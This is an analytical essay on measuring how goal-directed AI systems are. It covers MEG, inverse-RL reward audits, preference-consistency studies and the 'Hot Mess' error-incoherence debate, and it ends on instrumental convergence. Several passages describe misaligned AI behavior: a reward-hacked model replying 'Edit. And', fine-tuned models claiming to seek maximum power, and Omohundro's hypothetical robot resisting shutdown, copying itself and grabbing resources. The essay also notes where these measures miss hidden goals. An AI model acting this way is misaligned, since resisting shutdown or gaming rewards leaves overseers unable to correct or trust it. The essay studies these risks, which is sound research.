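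Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is on the left as often as on the right, and the mouse heads for it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The policies from step 2 all have the form "head for the cheese with probability p", and the best predictor has p = 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing left or right with equal probability gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69.

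These scores convert into odds. At 0.19 per choice, 12 choices are typically about ten times as probable under the cheese goal as under guessing. Goal A scores 0.020 per junction for the robot whose turns agreed with it at 12 of 20 junctions, so those 20 turns are 1.5 times as probable under goal A as under a coin flip.

Averaging over a short record of behavior overestimates MEG, because the observer picks the best-fitting level of success after seeing the data. MacDermott and colleagues say, incorrectly, that this average is unbiased. A coin-tossing robot has a true score of 0, but its estimated score over 20 junctions averages 0.026, which is more than A's 0.020. Trying many goals on the same record inflates the best score further.

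### What raises and lowers the score

Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by any number except zero leaves MEG unchanged. If a method fixes the rationality parameter β in advance, multiplying U can change the result. With β fixed at 1, doubling both utilities raises the average log probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse and its preferences are the same. MEG fits β to the behavior, so the doubling cancels out.

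The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 too. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely a performance is to be accidental, and a mouse is unlikely to miss the cheese reliably by accident. They also offer a signed version of the score, which is negative for any system that does worse than chance.

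MEG lies between 0 and the sum of ln|D| over all decisions. A system that chooses at random scores 0. A system scores the maximum if it follows the single best policy for U or the single worst one. If many policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at U. The mouse scores only 28 percent of the maximum if it finds the cheese 80 percent of the time, and only 71 percent if it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

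If the system's decisions have no effect on U, MEG is 0, because every policy then achieves the same utility and the most random one predicts behavior no better than guessing.

When decisions follow one another, as in a maze, each level of utility still has exactly one most random policy. This policy maximizes utility plus a bonus for randomness, and β sets how successful it is. The algorithm starts with some β, works backward from the last step to find the policy, and compares the utility that policy would achieve with what the system achieves. It then raises β if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. Prediction quality has a single peak as β varies, so these adjustments lead to the maximum.

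If the observer does not know the utility function, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights along with β. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Whether or not the utility function is known, the observer must be able to try out policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough.

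### An agent beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. The rest of the top row is a cliff. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the top right corner, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would.

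The first experiment used ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives some of the scores for the environment's own reward and for the best utility function the neural network found.

| ε | Environment's reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the behavior becomes more random, as they should. But the environment's reward scores poorly even at ε = 0.1, whereas an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because of the cliff. In MEG's model, an agent competent enough to make good moves reliably almost never makes a disastrous one, while an ε-greedy agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a slight detour. Only a low β makes such steps reasonably probable, and a low β predicts the good moves badly.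 The network could presumably score higher by finding a utility function that penalizes those steps less. An observer who trusted the best score would then conclude that the agent was pursuing something other than the reward its policy came from.

The second experiment used only optimal policies, but enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | Environment's reward | Best utility function found |
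|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. The score for the environment's reward therefore falls as the goal grows, except for a small rise at four squares. In the first row, the network's score is lower than the score for the environment's reward, so its search did not find the maximum.

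The network's score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares therefore predicts the policy better than the reward that produced it. With four squares, the difference is 16.5, so a typical run is about 15 million times as probable under the network's utility function as under the true reward. That utility function predicts the agent well in this grid, but it might fail if someone moved the nearest squares out of reach and the agent went to the others.

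### The gap between the top two goals

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score among all the candidate functions. Several goals can tie for that score, so a high MEG does not show that a system has a single dominant goal. Also reporting the gap between the best and second-best scores can help show whether one goal dominates.

Suppose the mouse's corridor also has an exit at one end, and the observer considers two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the exit. The mouse still heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, wherever the exit is.

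| Trials with the exit beside the cheese | Mouse heads for the exit | Exit's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.19 | 0 |

The cheese scores 0.19 in every row. If the exit is always beside the cheese, the two goals score the same. If the exit is beside the cheese in 75 percent of trials and at the opposite end in the rest, the gap between their scores is 0.15. In the last row the gap disappears again because the unsigned score counts avoiding the exit as well as seeking it. With the signed score, the exit would score −0.19 in that row and the gap would be 0.39.

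The gap measures how much better one goal predicts each choice, while the posterior measures how sure the observer is that it predicts better at all. Watching for longer can therefore raise the posterior without raising the gap. At a gap of 0.15 per trial, the cheese goal is about ten times as likely as the exit goal after 16 trials and around 10⁶⁴ times as likely after 1,000, but the gap is still 0.15.

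A gap of 0 can have different causes, and the size of the scores helps to tell them apart. If an observer watches a single-minded robot only at the first junction, goals A and B both score 0.37, because they favor the same turn and the robot takes it 90 percent of the time. If a robot instead pursues A on half its trips and B on the other half, 70 percent of its turns over whole trips match each goal, and both goals score 0.16 per trip. A robot that always pursues A scores 0.74 on A and 0 on B. Switching between goals therefore lowers both the best score and the gap, but clumsiness does too. An observer could distinguish the two only with a model that allows for switching.

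The gap also depends on how finely the list divides goals. Adding a near-copy of the best goal brings the gap close to 0, so the best goal should be compared with one that differs from it in some situation that matters.

### When a means scores as high as the end

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a system's decisions can affect an end only through some means. If the candidate goals include every utility function over the means and every one over the end, the best utility function over the means scores at least as high as the best one over the end.

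For any goal about the end, some goal about the means predicts behavior equally well. Any utility function over the end can be converted into one over the means by giving each state of the means the average utility that follows from it. The new function gives every policy the same expected utility as the old one, so it makes the same predictions.

If a mouse can get cheese only by pressing a lever, and presses it 80 percent of the time, "press the lever" and "get cheese" both score 0.19. The means can also score higher than the end. Suppose each of two levers releases cheese half the time, and the mouse always presses the left one. Its choice doesn't affect its chance of getting cheese, so "get cheese" scores 0, while "press the left lever" scores 0.69.

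The condition that every effect passes through the means is essential. The mouse in the corridor can reach the cheese only by moving left or right, but which way it should go depends on where the cheese is. It goes left half the time overall, so no goal about its own position scores above 0. The robot that had to cross the corridor to reach its charger met the condition until someone added a door leading straight from the hall to the charger.

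The theorem lets an observer find evidence of distant goals without waiting for the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that if a system's behavior shows it is pursuing a goal for next week, that behavior must also show it is pursuing one for tomorrow. But the theorem creates a problem for measuring concentration. If all of a system's goals can be reached only through one bottleneck, getting through that bottleneck will tie with or outscore every goal beyond it, whether the system has one final goal or ten.

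### Choosing the outcomes and the situations

The score depends on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. If the outcomes are the system's own actions, Shah's objection about the twitching robot applies, and every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. MEG avoids this by scoring only the effects of actions, so MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs.

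The score is too low when the utility function leaves out a variable that the goal depends on. Suppose people tell a robot to go left or right equally often, and it always obeys. The robot scores 0 if the utility function can refer only to where it ends up, and 0.69 if the function can also refer to the instruction. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

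The score depends just as much on the situations in which the system is observed. Two policies that differ only in their first move can score very differently, because that move may take one system into a maze it navigates perfectly and the other into a hall where it wanders at random. A goal may also predict behavior well only because it coincides with another goal in the situations observed, as "reach the coin" did in CoinRun.

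A possible remedy comes from *Discovering Agents* (2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. An experimenter could rewire the levers so that the left one no longer releases cheese. A mouse that wants cheese would switch to the right lever once it learned of the change, while a mouse acting from habit would keep pressing the left. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG in such altered situations but leave this to future work. They also have reservations about the earlier method because it gives only a yes or no, and its answer for the same mouse depends on whether the analyst has labeled some variables as "mechanisms", a term the method does not define.

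### A grid with no cheese, and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure with extreme cases. In the first, a mouse walks around a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is optimal. They object that, by this measure, an agent would count as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

If a grid contains no cheese, a measure that checked only whether behavior was optimal would count anything the mouse did as goal-directed toward cheese. MEG instead measures how much better the goal predicts behavior than guessing does, so it gives the mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of the behaviors provides any evidence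 about that goal. An observer could get evidence by putting cheese in the grid and watching the mouse again.

A harder case is a mouse that searches the empty grid systematically because it expects to find cheese there. Its behavior has an obvious explanation, yet it also scores 0 on getting cheese, because MEG uses the observer's model of the grid rather than the mouse's. As with the wasp in the sugar trap, the explanation has to include what the animal believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* partly does this by judging a model's moves against the map of its surroundings that researchers decode from its internal activity.

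In the other case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The formula gives 0 here, even if one models the mouse's moves as leading to different states with the same utility, because all policies still have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem about influence may not cover this case, since that model is possible. The score changes only if the observer cares about something the mouse can affect. If going left leads into the black hole sooner, and the mouse goes left 80 percent of the time, "fall in as soon as possible" scores 0.19, which seems right for a mouse with that habit.

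Their objection about several agents is more serious. MEG treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed behavior. If two mice compete for cheese and each adapts to the other, the best policy for one depends on how the other would respond, so finding it means solving a game. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required by known methods for solving such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can still score one mouse against the other's current habits, but the score may no longer hold once those habits change.

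### The dispute over objectivity

These cases, together with the problem of granularity, are why Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments about where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in output count as adapting. Deciding whether a thermostat is an agent, for example, requires all four. Without some rule about meaningful goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal definition and proof to later work.

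*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) responds to the worry that goals are only interpretations. It argues that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit by stating which candidate goals the score is relative to. This answers the charge of vagueness but concedes that the score depends on the candidates chosen. The paper adds that such a measure shows only that behavior is close to maximizing some utility function, not that any particular function is the system's own. This limit is expected, given the ties above.

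The mouse's score is relative to the choice of decisions, outcomes, candidate goals and situations, but observers who agree on these will all compute 0.19, just as people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is therefore correct if "objective" means free of modeling choices, but the conclusion is too strong if it means that the score measures only the observer's attitude.

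The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while MEG has only a few partial rules. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score, adding candidate goals never lowers the best score, and the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals lets us rank a means against its end. None of these rules determines which frame to use.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids the need to choose a frame, since different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but the weights may still contain the information it failed to extract. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on examples of both tasks and see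 which it performs well, unless the same solution works for both.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. One such use is comparing two versions of a system on the same outcomes, candidates and situations. The analyst should fix all three before seeing the behavior, because choosing the outcomes afterwards can give almost any reliable system a high score. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could help to choose between frames. For example, two observers who disagree about whether the mouse wants cheese or the left lever could each predict what it will do after the levers are rewired.

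## What has been measured in language models

There is no short list of likely goals for a language model, so some researchers infer a reward function from the text a model writes, and others fit a utility function to its choices or count how often it contradicts itself. Only the first approach measures how sure an observer is of the model's goal. The other two provide more or less direct evidence of whether the model has a single stable goal.

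### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues applied Bayesian IRL to models whose objective they already knew. They used reinforcement learning to make small language models write less toxic text, with rewards from a toxicity classifier. The original and retrained models then continued the same prompts, each adding about 20 words or word fragments. The researchers used these pairs of completions to try to recover the reward used in retraining.

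Bou and colleagues inferred weights for features that are averages of the model's internal activations as it processes the text. If the retrained model's completion earns Δ more reward than the original model's, the method gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−αΔ)) that the retrained model's completion is preferred. This is the exponential rule with two options. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

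The approximation treats the weights as independent, so the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix is the sum of the natural logarithms of the weights' variances. If ten weights each go from a variance of 1 to 0.5, the log-determinant falls from 0 to −6.9. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the five sequential rounds. The two posteriors predicted the preferred completion about equally well, in 76.0 percent of pairs after the single round and 75.2 percent after the five.

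A difference of 701 looks enormous, but it is spread over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B's internal vectors have 2,048 entries. With one weight per entry, the difference is 0.34 per weight, which makes a typical standard deviation 16 percent smaller. How far each posterior has narrowed from the prior depends on the prior variance, which is the same for every weight but which Bou and colleagues do not report. If it was 1, the figures are:

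| Model and procedure | Log-determinant | Weights | Average per weight | Typical standard deviation (prior = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, single round | −196 | 2,048 | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, five rounds | −897 | 2,048 | −0.44 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five rounds | −1,285 | 4,096 | −0.31 | 0.85 |

If the prior variance were 10, the same log-determinants would mean that the smaller model's standard deviations had fallen to 30 and 25 percent of their starting values, so the interpretation depends heavily on this missing number.

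Bou and colleagues take the larger model's lower log-determinant as a sign that its reward is easier to identify. But the larger model has twice as many weights, and they narrowed less on average. The log-determinant also doesn't show how the narrowing is distributed across the weights. A value of −897 could mean that every variance fell by 35 percent, or that 195 weights narrowed to a variance of 0.01 while the other 1,853 did not change.

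### Whether a narrower posterior is a better one

In this model, the posterior narrows almost automatically. The precision of a weight is 1 divided by its variance. A pair of completions that differ by d on a feature adds about α² × p(1 − p) × d² to the precision of that feature's weight, where p is the predicted probability that the first completion is preferred. With α = 1, p = 0.5 and d = 2, the pair adds 1, so a variance of 1 falls to about 0.5. The variance falls by the same amount whichever completion came from the retrained model. Labeling the completions by coin toss would also lower the log-determinant every round, probably faster, because p(1 − p) is largest when the two completions look equally good.

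Adding a pair never reduces precision, so if the fitting works properly, the posterior never widens, however badly the data conflict. Bou and colleagues nevertheless treat a widening posterior as a warning of conflict.

The comparison between one round and five is also hard to interpret, because Bou and colleagues do not say how much data the single round used. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches, so the gap between −196 and −897 must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the fitting procedure. If the single round used a fifth of the data, the gap shows that more data narrow a posterior. If it used all the data, the gap is an artifact of the approximation or of the extra fitting, since each round gets its own 3,000 optimization steps.

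The approximation can also hide the ambiguity that the method is meant to expose. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in the data, and each of their weights starts with a variance of 1. The data can determine only the sum of the weights, so each weight keeps a variance of at least 0.5. An approximation that treats the weights as independent gives each one the variance it would have if the other were known, which would fall to 0.01 with enough data.

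Evidence that the inferred reward was right has to come from elsewhere. Bou and colleagues retrained the original Llama-3.2-1B on the inferred reward and checked whether it became less toxic in the way the first retrained model had. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by hardly writing anything. Its entire reply to one prompt, a complaint about white writers, was "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a reward by doing something its designers did not want. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the model wrote fluent, relevant text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

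Rewards that do about equally well on recorded pairs can therefore lead to very different behavior once a system optimizes them. The retraining used only the posterior's mean, not its width, so the improvement after round one does not show that a narrower posterior is more accurate.

When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the posterior's uncertainty about the reward separated the affected completions from the clean ones fairly well. It scored 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58. An auditor could use this uncertainty to find texts on which the inferred reward is unreliable.

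All these results concern the observer's certainty and leave open whether the model has one aim or many.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closer to measuring how unified the model itself is. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, move through small grids one step at a time toward a goal square named in the prompt. In one layout, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal.

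The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went toward the key. In a third layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent). With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference.

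Without the door, "reach the goal square" still accounts for 97 percent of the model's moves, so an observer would call it the dominant goal. A goal that also puts a small value on keys would predict the remaining moves better. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association. The result is some evidence of a second, weaker aim, but a mistaken belief would also explain it. The prompt describes keys and doors, and a model that overlooked the missing door would have good reason to collect the key.

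The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, which it did correctly for roughly 70 percent of squares. They then compared the model's moves with the map decoded this way. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often pursued the goal sensibly, given an inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because two moves are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real map better than the decoded one. Editing the model's activity in a single layer did not change its moves, so it is unclear whether the model relies on the decoded information.

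### Ability and effort

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the second possibility with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model had to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was noisy. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated builder averages 18 and the model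 averages 17.1, then the model beats random by 2.1 centimeters and the builder beats it by 3, so the model's score is 2.1 / 3, or 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its limited skill.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and most of the others fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measuring skill allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to measure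 a fairly stable trait.

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its ability on a given goal. This differs from how concentrated its behavior is on a single goal. They point out that they assess only the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to be brief or to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early in the tower task may be weighing the task against one of these aims, or it may be careless. A perfect score would be no better as evidence of a single goal, because a model that used its full ability on whatever task it received would have a different dominant goal in every conversation.

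### One utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked whether a single utility function could account for a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and required each model to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a letter.

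Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the language model should pick x 84 percent of the time.

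The more capable the language model, the better this formula predicted choices left out of the fitting. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of options formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in 25 percent. When asked an open-ended question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

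The fit is good evidence that the choices follow a consistent ranking, but a system with ten aims and fixed weights would fit the formula as well as a system with one goal. The fit is evidence of unity only in that a system whose aims shifted from one question to the next would fail the test.

Later work has questioned whether models' preferences are even consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites several such results. Mazeika and colleagues had forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, and GPT-4o appeared to value some nationalities far above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Ajayi and colleagues found that models at every level of capability often prefer A to B but fail to prefer an improved version of A to B. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses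 depend heavily on its task.

A model can rank items consistently without valuing them consistently. For example, it could always rank a laptop above a phone and a phone above headphones, yet give prices for the three that contradict the trades it accepts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function in dollars can fit answers to questions about both single items and pairs of offers, and finds that the judgments are not self-consistent.

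The fit has remained good on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes that involved religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9 percent.

They then tested whether the models would work for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. This outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

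| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal to try hard, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed the difference. In three of the four subject areas, both outcomes saved lives, so a model that cared about lives in general would have tried hard in either case. But the models also wrote no better when offered a preferred outcome than when offered nothing.

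The utility function therefore predicts what a model picks when asked to choose, but does not detectably predict how well the model performs. An observer who had seen only the questionnaire would have been far too confident that the model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A system with one steady wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask what kind of failure to expect from advanced AI. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

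error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the correct result and the model's average result, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if nearly all of the error comes from scatter.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks ranged from science questions to repairing software. On every task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer stepping toward a target, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.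 They conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure behaves oddly when a model is usually right. One of the versions that Hägele and colleagues used scores an answer by its squared distance from the correct one, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. For a single question, it gives:

| Model's answers | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence | Effective number of answers |
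|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one particular wrong answer | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.38 |

In the last row, 90 percent of the error counts as incoherent even though every mistake is identical. When all of a model's mistakes are the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. A model that improves from the second row to the third becomes more consistent in the ordinary sense, but its incoherence score nearly doubles.

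Graham and colleagues also report cases in which the measure contradicts standard intuition. They reanalyzed the raw data of Hägele and colleagues with more conventional measures of consistency, and most of those measures showed the opposite trend.

The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that the share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with tiny variance and far smaller bias would count as extremely incoherent, but that would be no reassurance that it lacked harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the original paper, replied that this would still be a much better position, because the model's wrong goals would differ between copies and over time. He added that a hidden goal would show up as bias, since the system would consistently bring about one unwanted outcome. The third row of the table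 shows that this holds only if the system acts on the goal often enough. A system that did so in a tenth of runs, always in the same way, would look 90 percent incoherent.

A commenter on the post gave a better argument for the link to goals. If a model were very good at achieving objectives but had learned the wrong one, it would identify the best action for that objective and take it every time. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against that combination. Another commenter replied that randomizing is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where an opponent would exploit a predictable player.

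Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, at similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the available answers than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions and show little about the models.

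Bias doesn't prove that a model has a goal either, since a model that has memorized a wrong date will give that date every time. The study measures how repeatable errors are, which is only loosely related to whether a model has one goal and barely related to how sure an observer should be of it.

### Counting contradictory positions

Graham and colleagues measured models' consistency independently of their accuracy. They argue that a model can vary its answers without being incoherent, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may be indifferent to the answer. They therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once, and the researchers computed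 the entropy over these positions.

Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 percent of questions. Models deliberately trained on narrow bad behavior had much higher entropy. For example, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code had an entropy of 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions.

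When asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, the insecure-code model answered once that it always strives for maximum power and another time that it wants to make the world a better place. An observer who sampled only one answer might have reported a dominant goal. This model had also become less capable, scoring 78 percent on a school mathematics test where GPT-4.1 scored 94 percent, so some of its contradictions may be due to confusion. But most of the other retrained models kept their mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the standard models did.

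Another model was retrained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier work had described it as adopting his persona. When users ask "Who are you?", it often answers as the chancellor of Germany. Graham and colleagues found that it is equally likely to name Hitler when users ask "Who am I?" Adopting his persona would not explain that result, so a strong association with Hitler is a better explanation. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, and usually report how often they misbehave. That rate does not distinguish a model that steadily pursues a bad aim with partial success from one that switches between incompatible characters.

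Of these studies, this one is the most directly relevant to a model's unity, but it measures positions, not goals. As Graham and colleagues acknowledge, developers train their models to answer many questions of this kind in a fixed way. A model can therefore give the same trained answer 20 times regardless of what it would do when acting on its own. Rare departures are also easy to miss. If a model took a different position in 1 percent of its answers, a set of 20 answers would have an 82 percent chance of not including it.

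## Whether a dominant goal signals instrumental risk

A model that takes the same position in all 20 of its answers may well have a single stable goal. This matters for safety only if having such a goal makes dangerous behavior more likely. Researchers usually worry about instrumental risk, the risk that a system seeks resources, influence or its own survival as means to its goal.

The classic argument for expecting this comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which Clark quotes. Omohundro imagines a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argues, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program in these tendencies, because staying on and gaining computing power help the robot win more games. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012),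 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point. Things such as survival, resources and better technology raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This claim is known as instrumental convergence.

The argument assumes very little about the goal, so a harmless-sounding goal is no protection. But a dominant goal leads to instrumental risk only if all of the following hold:

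1. One goal explains the system's behavior much better than any rival does.
2. The system keeps pursuing that goal in new situations.
3. Resources, influence or survival would help it to reach the goal.
4. The system can recognize this and act on it.
5. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

Measures of the observer's confidence address only the first condition. A system that really is single-minded is also more likely to meet the last one, because it has less to lose on other goals. This doesn't establish whether an observer can tell that a system is single-minded in this sense.

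### A chess engine with a clear goal

The goal of winning predicts a strong chess engine's moves better than any other goal one could name. The engine captures pieces, controls the center and protects its king as means to winning, so it seeks resources, influence and survival, but only on the board. Its only options are legal moves, and its model of the world covers only the board, so it does not represent its own off switch. Omohundro's robot might play the same games move for move, and an observer who saw only the games would compute the same lead and entropy for both. The robot is more dangerous because it can represent the world outside the game and act in it.

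The other conditions can fail too. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" stopped predicting the agent's moves once the researchers moved the coin. This kind of failure is not very reassuring, because the goal that does carry over to new situations may be worse than the one the observer identified. A system that runs on a mix of heuristics may have no single goal to carry over.

Whether survival and resources would help depends on the goal. Clark's argument covers only goals that require the system to keep operating, and he notes that some don't, because the system can delegate them or start a process that no longer needs it. For example, a robot that only has to deliver one parcel by noon gains nothing from operating after noon. The dominant goal may also itself be to acquire money or access. Such a goal would be a warning sign whether it was the system's final aim or only a means that predicts behavior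 as well as the final aim does. In both cases the goal's content signals the risk, and its lead over other candidate goals only adds confidence that the observer has identified it correctly.

### What holds for most goals

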